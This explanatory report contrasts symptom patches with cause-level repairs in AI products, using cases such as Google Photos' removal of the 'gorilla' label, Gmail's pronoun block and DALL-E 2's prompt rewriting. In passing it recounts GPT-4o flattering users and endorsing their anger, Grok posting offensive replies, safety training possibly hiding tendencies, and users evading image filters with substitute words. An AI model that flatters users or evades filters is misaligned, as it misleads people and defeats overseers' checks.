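# Symptom patches: how developers responded to early failures of image and language models

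## Where a developer can change what a model does

A symptom patch is a change to an AI product that keeps a failure from appearing but leaves its cause in the model or its training data. A cause-level repair changes the data, the training or the model to remove the tendency to fail. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, its developer can block every reply that mentions the medicine, or can find out what in the training led to that answer and retrain the model. At least at first, both fixes look much the same to users, who stop seeing the bad answer.

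A developer has this choice because a model is only one part of a product. The model is the part that has learned from examples to turn an input (a sentence, a photograph) into an output (a reply, a picture, a label), and other software surrounds it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

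### One request, from training data to screen

The training data, gathered months before a user types a prompt, determines much of what an image generator draws. It consists of pictures with captions, and the developer can change which ones go in and how heavily each one counts. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, after using classifiers (models that sort items into categories) to remove violent and sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a side effect of this filtering. The filters cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% but of "man" by only 6%, and a model trained on the filtered images responded to the prompt "a ceo" with almost only men. OpenAI then gave some of the remaining images extra weight, which brought both words to within about 1% of their original frequency.

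A change to the training data can affect every product that uses the resulting model, but it has no effect until someone trains a model on the new data. Pre-training, the long first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Post-training comes next and uses less computing power. Developers show the model good answers, then have it produce its own and rate them with "reward signals"; training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers can change the sample answers, the signals and the weight of each signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024, each involving new post-training. That pace is probably near the fast end of the range. *Patching LLMs Like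 Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) puts major releases at once or twice a year and describes retraining for every separate fix as too costly to be practical.

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. The pirate request does not change them. A developer can replace the whole set with an older one, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025. That rollback took about 24 hours, but a rollback also discards whatever the update had improved. Researchers can also edit weights directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, describes methods that locate the layer where a model stores a particular fact and rewrite the fact there. Early methods substantially damaged the model's other abilities, but newer ones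 do much less damage.

When a request arrives, the product can refuse it, match it against a list of banned words, or edit it before the model receives it, which is called prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a product in which ChatGPT expanded short requests into detailed ones and removed the names of public figures. "A poster for a school play about pirates" might reach the image model as a paragraph about sails and lettering. Early versions changed requests too much and sometimes added people the user had not asked for. A developer can also change the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the product places ahead of the conversation. This can be done quickly. OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that its April 2025 update was misbehaving, and it had a new system prompt in place by late that night. But changing even one sentence affects every user whose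 conversation starts with that prompt.

If the user follows up with "make the ship bigger", the model needs the earlier conversation to understand the request. The product therefore passes the model a context, the text it works from when it produces its next reply, including the conversation so far. A developer can shorten the context or add reminders to it, again without any training. If the developer cuts too much, the model no longer has the earlier text about the ship. Keeping the whole conversation can cause another problem, because models can get worse at following instructions over many exchanges, as Barez and colleagues note, and this includes the developer's own instructions.

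Developers can adjust less at the next stage, when the model produces its raw output, but OpenAI made a change here for DALL-E 3 without altering the model's weights. When a classifier flagged a finished picture as racy, the system ran the request again with a setting that steered generation away from such images. On prompts chosen to provoke unintended or borderline racy pictures, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7% in the launch version.

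Next is the output filter, usually a separate model that checks whether the result complies with the application's rules, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) defines it. An input filter checks the prompt in the same way. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through the full system. With the main model, 77.0% of them ended in a harmless picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced forbidden images that a user would have seen. The prompts were deliberately hard, so these shares don't show how the system performs in ordinary use. Developers can tighten a filter without retraining the model behind it, but a tighter filter also blocks more innocent requests, and simple filters are easy to get around. Users of early DALL-E 3 versions could do so by asking for "red liquid" instead of "blood".

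The last place a developer can make changes is the interface, which includes the buttons, the menus, the limits on use, and whether the product is switched on. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, began posting offensive replies after a faulty update. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. Switching a product off works on any fault, but it also takes the product away from people who would never have encountered the fault.

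Other developers use these layers too. xAI's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lists safety training, system prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs.

### Why a learned behaviour has no line to correct

The Grok failure was unusual because its developers could identify the words that caused it and delete them. The update had brought old instructions back into use. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the Grok team described running "multiple ablations", which means removing parts to see what changes, until it had isolated three passages. One was an instruction to reply to posts "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

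Developers do not write a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. A training algorithm adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake, over an enormous number of examples. As Barez and colleagues put it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An image model computes each label from a very large number of weights, many of which it also uses to label every other photograph. A developer who wants to remove one wrong label will therefore not find a weight that produces only that label, and reducing the weights that contribute most to it will usually change other labels too. The success of newer editing methods suggests that such targeted changes are difficult rather than impossible, at least for single facts, but a broad habit is harder to locate in the weights.

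A developer who examines the code and settings that control training may not find a single faulty part either. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, though no instruction called for this. An engineer could read each change in the settings, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the sycophancy came from several changes combined, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

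### Three tests for a fix

A developer's announcement that a problem is fixed doesn't show which kind of fix the developer made, but three tests can help determine this. In the removal test, testers take the fix away and see whether the failure returns. In the transfer test, they look for the same failure in other products or later models that share the cause. In the neighbour test, they try inputs close to the reported one to see whether the fix works for them and whether it harms the results for legitimate inputs.

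An invented spam filter illustrates the places where a developer can change what a model does. The filter has learned a weight for each word from old, labelled mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a new message and sends the message to the spam folder if the total is above 5. "Prescription", "refill" and "pills" each have a weight of 2, "order" has a weight of 1.5, and all other words have a weight of 0. Northgate Pharmacy, a legitimate business, writes to a customer: "Your prescription refill is ready to order." The message scores 5.5, so it goes to the spam folder.

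The company that runs the filter adds a rule to always deliver mail from Northgate's address, which resolves the complaint within minutes. If the company removes the rule, Northgate's next message scores 5.5 and is blocked again, so the filter fails the removal test. It also fails the transfer test, because the company uses the same word weights to screen the contact form on its website, where the rule does not apply, and Northgate's messages are blocked there too. Among neighbouring cases, a second pharmacy that sends the same sentence is still blocked, while a fraudster who forges Northgate's address now gets through.

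Suppose the company instead looks for the cause and finds that its training mail contained hardly any genuine messages from pharmacies. It adds a few thousand and retrains. "Prescription" and "refill" drop to 0.5 each, and Northgate's message scores 2.5, so it arrives even after the company deletes the special rule. The second pharmacy's message also gets through, as does the contact form once it has the new weights. But a neighbour test shows that "Pills without prescription, order today", which used to score 5.5, now scores 4, so this spam reaches the inbox. Repairing the cause can have side effects just as a patch can, and they may be harder to foresee.

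Some fixes fall between a patch and a repair. Suppose the company retrains the filter, but the only new examples it adds are messages from Northgate. The filter may then learn a weight of −3 for the word "Northgate" and leave its other weights unchanged. Northgate's mail, which carries the name in its signature, scores 2.5 and arrives. Without the name, it would score 5.5, the same as mail from every other pharmacy. The exemption is still there, but it is now in the weights instead of a separate rule that someone could delete. The difference between patch and repair is therefore one of degree, and knowing that a company retrained its model isn't enough to tell which it made. Retraining can hide a tendency as well as remove it, and Barez and colleagues cite research arguing that safety training often hides it.

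The tests can also give conflicting results. Arif and colleagues propose a fix that places a short string of learned numbers in front of every input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. This fix fails the removal test because taking the string away restores the original model exactly. But strings trained to reduce toxic language on one collection of prompts also reduced it on a different collection, which is more than a list of banned words could be expected to do.

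One of OpenAI's fixes for DALL-E 2 comes close to a clean repair. The model's predecessors sometimes reproduced training pictures instead of making new ones. OpenAI found that the copied pictures all had many near-duplicates in the training data, removed the duplicates (almost a quarter of the data), and trained again. It then reran the 50,000 prompts on which it had first measured the problem and found no copies. It also compared each new picture with the entire training set, in case the model was copying an image other than the one paired with the prompt, and again found none. These results did not depend on a filter. However, the prompts all came from the training data, so the check was narrower than its size suggests.

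OpenAI treated one fault at both the symptom and the cause. From late 2025 its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and they also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but scored answers higher when they mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions fell after OpenAI withdrew the option in March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which never offered it, used the words more than its predecessor had, so the habit had transferred to a later model. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can compare the model's behaviour with and without it. To fix the cause,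 OpenAI dropped the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, and OpenAI's post gives no figures for a model trained afterwards.

Developers responded to three earlier and more serious failures by making changes at three different points in the system. In 2015 Google restricted the output of Google Photos by removing "gorilla" from the labels it could attach to a picture. In 2022 OpenAI changed the input to DALL-E 2 by adding words such as "black" or "female" to some prompts. In 2023 Microsoft changed the interface of Bing's chatbot by limiting how many messages a user could send before having to start a new conversation.

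## Deleting a label: Google Photos and "gorilla"

Google Photos stores people's pictures and sorts them by what they show, so a user can open a folder of dogs or search for "birthday party" without having typed any captions. When Google launched it in May 2015, the sorting relied on an image classifier, a model that scores a photograph for every word on a fixed list, called the label set. The classifier can label a picture only with words from that set.

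### From a photograph to a label

*Excavating AI* explains that a developer builds a classifier to tell apples from oranges by collecting and labeling thousands of pictures of each and training a neural network on them. The network learns whatever patterns separate the two sets of pictures.

Suppose an app runs a classifier on a photo of a woman at an outdoor concert at dusk. In this invented example, the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are 0.88 for "concert", 0.74 for "gorilla", 0.69 for "person" and 0.66 for "chimpanzee". The app shows every label that reaches a threshold of 0.70, so the photo appears in the "concert" and "gorilla" folders but narrowly misses "person".

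If the developer deletes "gorilla" from the labels that the app can show, the photo appears only under "concert". This hides the word that revealed the model's confusion but doesn't change the model, which still produces the same scores from the same pixels. The score for "person" is still too low, so a search for people still misses the woman. A photo of a real gorilla that scores 0.97 for "gorilla" also loses that label.

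In some classifiers the scores add up to 1, and deleting one offensive label can cause another to appear. For example, a photo of a Black person might score 0.50 for "gorilla", 0.25 for "person", 0.20 for "chimpanzee" and 0.05 for everything else. With a threshold of 0.30, the app shows only "gorilla". If the developer removes that label and rescales the remaining scores to add up to 1, "person" rises to 0.50 and "chimpanzee" to 0.40, so the app shows both. Public accounts of Google Photos don't describe which design it used, but this risk is a reason to delete similar labels as well.

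A developer could instead raise the threshold for one label. At 0.80, the system would no longer label the woman's photo "gorilla", but it would also miss a real gorilla behind smeared glass that scores 0.76, and it would still make a worse mistake that scores 0.83. Google made a similar adjustment in April 2020. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Google's image-labelling service for businesses returned "gun" for a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. Google said that such errors occurred across a range of skin tones and that it had adjusted the confidence scores for firearms.

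Another option is to show "gorilla" only when the score for "person" is very low. That would keep the label on most pictures of gorillas but remove it from those that also show a visitor. It would not prevent the worst mistakes, in which the model gives a photo of a human being almost no score for "person".

### A rare error in billions of photos

Suppose users upload 10 billion photos of people and the classifier wrongly labels one in a million of them "gorilla". That error rate is tiny by the usual standards of image recognition, but it produces 10,000 insulting labels. A test before launch would probably miss the fault, because the chance of seeing even one such error in 100,000 photos is below 10%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is under one in a million, the developer would need to test about three million photos without a mistake.

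An average error rate also doesn't show whose photos are mislabeled. If all 10,000 errors occur in the 5% of photos that show dark-skinned people, the rate for those photos is one in 50,000, and for all others it is zero. If dark-skinned people appear in only 1% of the test photos, the test contains 1,000 relevant pictures, and the chance of catching the fault drops to about 2%. Errors also cluster, because photos of one person taken in the same light on the same evening look alike. If each affected person had 80 mislabeled photos, the 10,000 errors would affect only 125 people.

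Deleting the "gorilla" label stops the model from misapplying it the same day, whereas retraining that made the model a hundred times more accurate would still leave 100 mistaken uses.

### The report and the removal

On the evening of 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) recounts that he noticed the app had begun to sort them by subject. One folder was named "gorillas". According to Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, the folder held more than 80 photos that Alciné had taken of a Black friend at a concert nearly a year earlier.

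Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces a further message, in which he said the app did this only with pictures that included this friend. Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social products, answered within two hours and asked permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that a couple of hours later Zunger wrote that Google was working on a fix.

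Alciné reported that two photos still came up under both "gorilla" and "gorillas", and Zunger passed this on to the engineers. On the Monday, Zunger announced that Google would stop using "gorillas" as a label and said the team was still clearing up search results, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Google fixes software that tagged blacks as 'gorillas'*. The same wrong label could appear separately in folders and in search, so Google had to deal with both.

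Google also promised longer-term work on both the words it used to label photos and the image recognition itself. Rappler, citing The Wall Street Journal, quotes a spokeswoman who apologised and said Google was looking at how to prevent such mistakes in future. At least in Google's public statements, the removal was therefore at first a stopgap until the company could fix the cause.

### Why the model confused people with gorillas

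Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave their explanation eight years later, in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said Google had put too few photos of Black people in the training collection, so the model confused darker-skinned faces with gorillas. They also said nobody caught the problem before launch because Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature.

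Zunger's remarks in 2015 point to a wider fault. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) quotes him as saying that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, which a shortage of photos of Black people cannot explain. Such a shortage may still have contributed, since the model may have confused people with animals in general, but done so more often, or with different animals, for the people it had the fewest examples of. None of these accounts gives error rates by skin colour, so how much each factor contributed is unknown. In a later account, Alciné recalls public figures defending Google by saying it had taken care to collect pictures of "diverse people". He replies that gathering enough data to satisfy internal quality checks is different from preventing inherited assumptions.

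More photos would not have solved one part of the problem. Standard training penalises a wrong label by how confident the model was in it, not by how much it hurts people. Equally confident mistakes therefore count the same, whether the model calls a white man a dog or a Black woman a gorilla, because the photos don't show the history of the second insult. A developer has to add that knowledge, either by penalising some mistakes more heavily during training or by putting a rule on the output. Google took the second approach, in a crude form, when it deleted the label. Even a developer with excellent training data might want such a rule.

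Metz describes removing the category as the easiest fix. Alciné compared the problem to making lasagna, where getting the ingredients wrong early on makes the whole dish worse and is very hard to undo. Fixing the underlying problem would mean collecting more pictures of Black people, retraining the model, measuring errors separately for different skin tones, and restoring the label. Michael Marconi, a Google spokesman, told The New York Times that the company had diversified its image collections and worked with experts. Google never restored the label, so users had no way to judge the result.

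Collecting better data can also harm the people it comes from. In 2019 Google wanted to scan more dark-skinned faces for a facial-recognition feature on Android phones, and the contractors it hired reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

### Which words the block covered in 2018 and 2023

In the first large outside test, published in January 2018, WIRED magazine put more than 40,000 images of animals into Google Photos and searched for them by name. New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) reports that the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". The app did find baboons, gibbons and marmosets, and The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) adds orangutans. Google confirmed to WIRED that it had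 removed the terms because of the 2015 incident.

The app found capuchin and colobus monkeys as long as the search did not include the word "monkey". So the classifier could recognize the animals and the photos were in the index, but the app blocked searches containing that word. The block also did not follow zoology. Baboons are monkeys and orangutans are great apes, and users could search for both, but not for chimpanzees.

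The New York Times repeated the exercise in 2023, testing the photo apps of Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft with 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and this time no baboons or orangutans either. The only primates it found were lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans than apes are.

| Search in Google Photos | 2018 test (over 40,000 images) | 2023 test (44 images) |
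|---|---|---|
| gorilla, chimpanzee, monkey | no results | no results |
| baboon, orangutan | found | no results |
| gibbon, marmoset | found | not reported |
| capuchin, colobus | found, unless the search included "monkey" | not reported |
| lemur | not reported | found |

Google probably widened the block between the two tests. Marconi said that Google had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, which goes well beyond blocking four words.

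The tests alone could not establish that the app had changed, because a search has more chances to succeed in a huge collection. A classifier that recognises only one baboon photo in ten would find about 30 in a collection of 300, and a tester would conclude that baboon search works. If the collection held a single baboon photo, the same classifier would return nothing nine times out of ten, and a tester would conclude that it fails. The newspaper's 44 images covered people, objects and many kinds of animal, so they can have included only a few pictures of each primate. The app's success with cats, kangaroos and lemurs makes it less likely that the classifier was simply poor at recognising animals, but ruling that out would have required running the same large collection again in 2023. Neither test shows when a change took place.

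Both tests also measured the patch's side effects rather than the original fault, since they counted the animals that users could no longer find. Outsiders could not check whether the model behind the app still gave photos of Black people a high score for "gorilla", because Google had removed the label that would have shown it, so only Google could run the removal test.

### Google's other products, and Apple's

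In 2018 Google Lens, which identifies objects through a phone's camera, would not name a gorilla either, but Google Assistant and Google Cloud Vision, the labelling service for businesses, did. Google evidently could recognise gorillas and chose which products would name them. A plausible reason is that a missing label matters more to a company sorting wildlife pictures than to a family, and fewer people would see a mistake in the company's results. But a service that labels every gorilla correctly can still occasionally label a person as one.

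By 2023 Google Lens could suggest a dog's breed from a photo. When The New York Times gave it photos of a gorilla, a chimpanzee, a baboon and an orangutan, it named none of them and offered only similar-looking pictures. For the gorilla, those pictures showed other gorillas. The newspaper took this as a sign that the technology recognises the animal and that Google is afraid to label it. That seems fair, but a search for similar pictures compares patterns without needing names, so good matches are weaker evidence of recognition than a correct label would be.

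Apple Photos had almost the same gap. A user with gorilla pictures in his collection got no results for "gorilla" on an iPhone, according to *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019), and another user complained on Apple's support forum that year about missing monkeys. In the 2023 test, Apple's app found most animals but almost no primates. A search for "gorilla" did return a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape, because the app could read the word on the packaging. Apple's search therefore did not block the word itself, only its use as a description of what a picture shows. Apple declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown, but it may have learned from Google's embarrassment.

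The results from the other two apps are less informative. Microsoft's OneDrive returned nothing for any animal, which suggests a weak search rather than a block. Amazon Photos returned a range of primates for "gorilla" and was just as imprecise with other animals, so Amazon had apparently not blocked the word. A test of 44 images could not show whether Amazon was running the risk that Google was avoiding. Flickr, the photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, launched automatic tagging around the same time as Google Photos. It labeled a Black man "ape" and the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". The Guardian reports that the company apparently then removed "ape" from its tags altogether, as Google had done with "gorilla".

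A later failure in Google's Nest home-security camera is the closest this case comes to a test of whether the fix carried over to other products. The camera used AI to work out whether someone on a property was familiar or a stranger. Years after the Photos incident, it mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google rushed to fix the problem before customers had the product. Deleting a label from Google Photos could not have prevented this, because the camera was a different product with a different task.

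The only source for the Nest incident is an unnamed person who worked at Google at the time. The New York Times does not report whether the camera shared a model or training pictures with Photos, or what the fix was. The weakness may have carried over from Photos, or Google may have made the same mistake again with new data. Either way, knowing about the problem in 2015 did not keep it out of a later system. It may have helped Google catch the error sooner, since the company's own testers found it first in Nest, while a user found it in Photos after launch. Several later examinations, including AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, found related faults in products already on the market.

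### The case for leaving the label out

Google defended the block, with Marconi saying that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, made the same argument to The New York Times. She thought that people rarely need software to label a gorilla, and that doing it wrongly spreads a harmful stereotype. Google had dismissed her in 2021 after a public dispute, so she had no obvious motive to protect the company.

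Removing the "gorilla" label is hard to fault as a decision about what a photo app should display. Users who can't search for gorillas can still find their zoo photos by scrolling to the date. That is a minor inconvenience compared with seeing a friend labeled with a centuries-old racist insult by the company that stores their family photos.

Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" Similar technology steers cars and helps police look for suspects. Removing a label doesn't help such systems, because a car, for example, still has to detect pedestrians. Ordóñez didn't dispute the risk to Google's reputation. He speculated that Google and Apple might by then have been able to tell primates from people, and that the companies kept the feature off in case it failed again. Alciné said he would never have faith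 in this AI.

Mitchell and Ordóñez can both be right, because blocking the label can be a good decision for a photo app and still be worthless as evidence about the model. It is harder to say how long the block should last. Mitchell supported removing the label "at least for a while", which implies that it would return once the technology improved. But she also pointed out that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will come to light, and that one mistake is enough to do great social damage. Even the hundredfold gain in the earlier example left 100 insulting labels. If the label can't return until the technology meets her standard, no realistic improvement will be enough, and the temporary block will become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

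Removing the label also weakens the incentive to fix the cause. Once the label is gone, further work on the confusion brings Google no visible benefit in Photos, and restoring the label brings a small benefit and a large risk. New York Magazine suspected in 2018 that a proper fix was not worth the money and time to Google. There is no direct evidence of the company's motives, and Marconi's account of better data suggests that some work continued. At little risk, Google could have switched the label on internally and published its error rates for people of different skin tones. That would have addressed Ordóñez's worry without showing the label to users.

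### Photo search in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no careful public test of primate search in Google Photos from 2025 or 2026. Museum of Failure's *Google Photos* states that the block was still in place nearly a decade later, but describes no test. In Shah's June 2026 article, *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, users complain that the new search struggles with simple requests such as finding a monkey at the zoo. The cause might be the old block, or it might equally be poor search in general, since the same users complain that it no longer finds text inside pictures.

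Anyone who repeated the 2018 test today would have to test two systems. Google has added Ask Photos, a conversational search that runs on its Gemini models. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* describes it as an option that users switch on, with classic search as the default. Google has also extended classic search from simple keywords to everyday descriptions, which gives people many more ways to ask for a gorilla, such as "the big black ape behind the glass". It is unknown whether Google's block, which depends on words, catches such phrases.

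The app still withholds results for certain words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported a user's finding that Ask Photos would not search his own pictures for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints". "Hemp" brought up the cannabis pictures at once, and searches for beer and cigarettes worked normally. As with the capuchins in 2018, the software could find the pictures, but not when the search used a particular word.

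Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety filters treat a search of private photos like a request to a chatbot. If so, they block the user's query before any search begins, whereas in 2015 Google removed a label from the output. The article acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the user also got no results in classic search, which does not run on Gemini. The report rests mainly on one user's complaint, and Google had not yet responded when it was published. Although it doesn't concern gorillas directly, it shows how easily a list of blocked words can miss a related word, and how such a list can stop people from doing something harmless, such as looking for their own pictures of cannabis in a place where it is legal.

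### Pronouns in Gmail

Google used the same method on language in 2018. Smart Compose, a Gmail feature, suggests the next few words as a user types an email. Its language model gives each possible next word a probability based on the text it was trained on, and Gmail shows a suggestion when the probability is high enough. *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (Dave, 2018) reports that a Google research scientist noticed a problem that January after typing "I am meeting an investor next week" and getting the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?"

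The model's training data contained many more emails and documents in which the investor was a man. Alternative Press' *Google removes gender-based pronouns from this Gmail feature* reports that Gmail product manager Paul Lambert's team tried several workarounds and found them unreliable. The team then stopped the feature from suggesting any gendered pronouns, including "him" and "her". After "I love", it might suggest "you" or "it".

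Smart Compose's vocabulary corresponds to the label set in the classifier example, and Google stopped the product from displaying a handful of words. The model can still rate "him" far above "her" after a sentence about an investor. Google estimated that the ban affected fewer than 1% of Smart Compose's predictions, so users lost very little, probably less than they lost when Google Photos removed the "gorilla" label. Google told Mashable that the ban was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018, so it didn't take a public complaint to prompt it.

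Deleting words works here because a writing aid can skip the suggestion and let the user type the pronoun, but a translator has to produce a complete sentence. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Global News, which carried a longer version of the Reuters report, found that Google Translate turned a neutral Turkish sentence about a soldier into "he's a soldier". Microsoft's and Alibaba's tools did the same, while Amazon's used "she". The English sentence needs a subject, so blocking both pronouns would break the translation. AI experts asked the companies to show several possible translations with a disclaimer. The model would still favor the same pronoun, but users would at least see that the software had selected it.

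## Adding words to prompts: DALL-E 2

An image generator has to supply details that the user left out, as a machine translator does when it must choose between "he" and "she". The prompt "a photo of a CEO", for example, doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour. For that prompt, DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released to a limited group in April 2022, almost always showed a white man. That July, OpenAI began adding words such as "black" and "female" to some prompts before the model received them, and the pictures became more varied.

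### How the model fills the gaps in a prompt

DALL-E 2 first uses CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to convert the prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A network called the prior turns those numbers into another list, which describes the content and style of a suitable picture. A network called the decoder then starts from random noise and gradually removes it, leaving a small picture that fits the description. Two more networks enlarge the picture. The noise is different on every run, so repeating a prompt for a CEO produces a picture of a different person each time.

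The training data largely determines what these CEOs have in common. OpenAI wrote in June 2022 that generative models try to match the distribution of their training data. If 85% of the training pictures captioned "CEO" showed men, a model that matched them exactly would draw a man 85% of the time. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) calls such prompts under-specified, because the model has to fill in the missing details from its training data.

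Models can also exaggerate real-world imbalances. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 faces of software developers with Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL-E 2. An automatic classifier counted 99% as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. One likely reason is guidance, a common setting that makes each picture match the prompt more closely but reduces variety. If most CEOs in the training data are men in suits, guidance makes the results even more likely to show men in suits.

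OpenAI knew before the release that DALL-E 2 had inherited biases from its training data, and it published a document on the model's risks that warned of them. Traylor's *No quick fix* describes two of OpenAI's own examples: the prompt "a builder" produced only images of men, and "a flight attendant" produced only images of women.

### The announcement

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a "new technique" that made DALL-E's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The company said it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

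OpenAI did not explain the technique. "At the system level" suggests a change around the model, but a reader could easily have taken the announcement to mean that the model itself had improved. The company also left out the two percentages behind its ratio. The figure could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%. Since the later figure cannot exceed 100%, the earlier one cannot have been above about 8%, so the ratio reveals more about how uniform the pictures had been than about how varied they became.

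Two days later OpenAI started inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling extra credits at $15 for 115. It also gave users the right to sell their pictures. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) listed the new technique among the safety improvements, this time with "CEO" as the example. With the beta so close, OpenAI had a strong reason to prefer a change that needed no retraining.

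### The words on the signs

*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that on the day of the announcement, Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to the end of some prompts. His prompt stopped where the sign's text should begin, so the model treated whatever came next as that text.

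New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt "A person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A request for pixel art of a person holding a text sign produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and a request for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

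These pictures support the idea that words were added to the prompts, because the lettering matched the person shown. A model trained on many photos of protests might produce a sign reading "BLACK" without a hidden word in the prompt, but it would be unlikely to produce one reading "FEMALE" or to make the person match the sign. A hidden word explains both the lettering and the match. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless the prompt does.

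The sign test could not show how often OpenAI added words. Users shared the striking results rather than the blank or garbled signs, and nobody appears to have published a count. The test would also miss any words that OpenAI inserted in the middle of a prompt.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. If a prompt described a generic person, the system instructed DALL-E 2 to add a particular race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI declined to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

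World population is an unusual target for pictures of an occupation. The weight for gender is simple, since about half of all people are women. But roughly three in five people live in Asia and fewer than one in five in Africa, so weights that followed these figures closely would make most of the CEOs pictured Asian. An American user might have expected the mix of an American office, the standard most researchers have used. OpenAI did not say in its statement how it divided the world's population into races.

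### What the added words can change

A short formula gives the effect of the change:

share after = qw + (1 − q)b

Here *b* is the share of a group, such as women, in the images the model produces without added words. The weight *w* is the share of women among the words that OpenAI adds, and *q* is the share of prompts that the addition effectively changes. Women appear at the rate *w* in images from those prompts and at the old rate *b* in all other images.

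Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model by itself draws women for 5% of CEOs and that the word OpenAI adds is "female" half the time. If the added words take effect in 60% of prompts, the share of women among CEOs is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, or 32%.

| Prompt | Women if *q* = 0 | Women if *q* = 0.6 | Women if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 5% | 32% | 45.5% |
| teacher | 70% | 58% | 52% |
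| nurse | 98% | 69% | 55% |

The same rule raises the share of women among images of CEOs and of men among images of nurses, so OpenAI doesn't need to know in advance which way the model's images are skewed. Subtracting *w* from both sides of the formula shows that the remaining distance from the target is (1 − q)(b − w). With *q* at 0.6, every occupation therefore moves 60% of the way to the target, whatever its starting point. The most skewed occupations change the most but remain the most skewed.

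The column for *q* = 0 shows the result of the removal test. Once OpenAI stops adding words, the share returns to *b*, so the change fails the test completely. No experiment is needed to show this, because editing a prompt does not change the model's weights.

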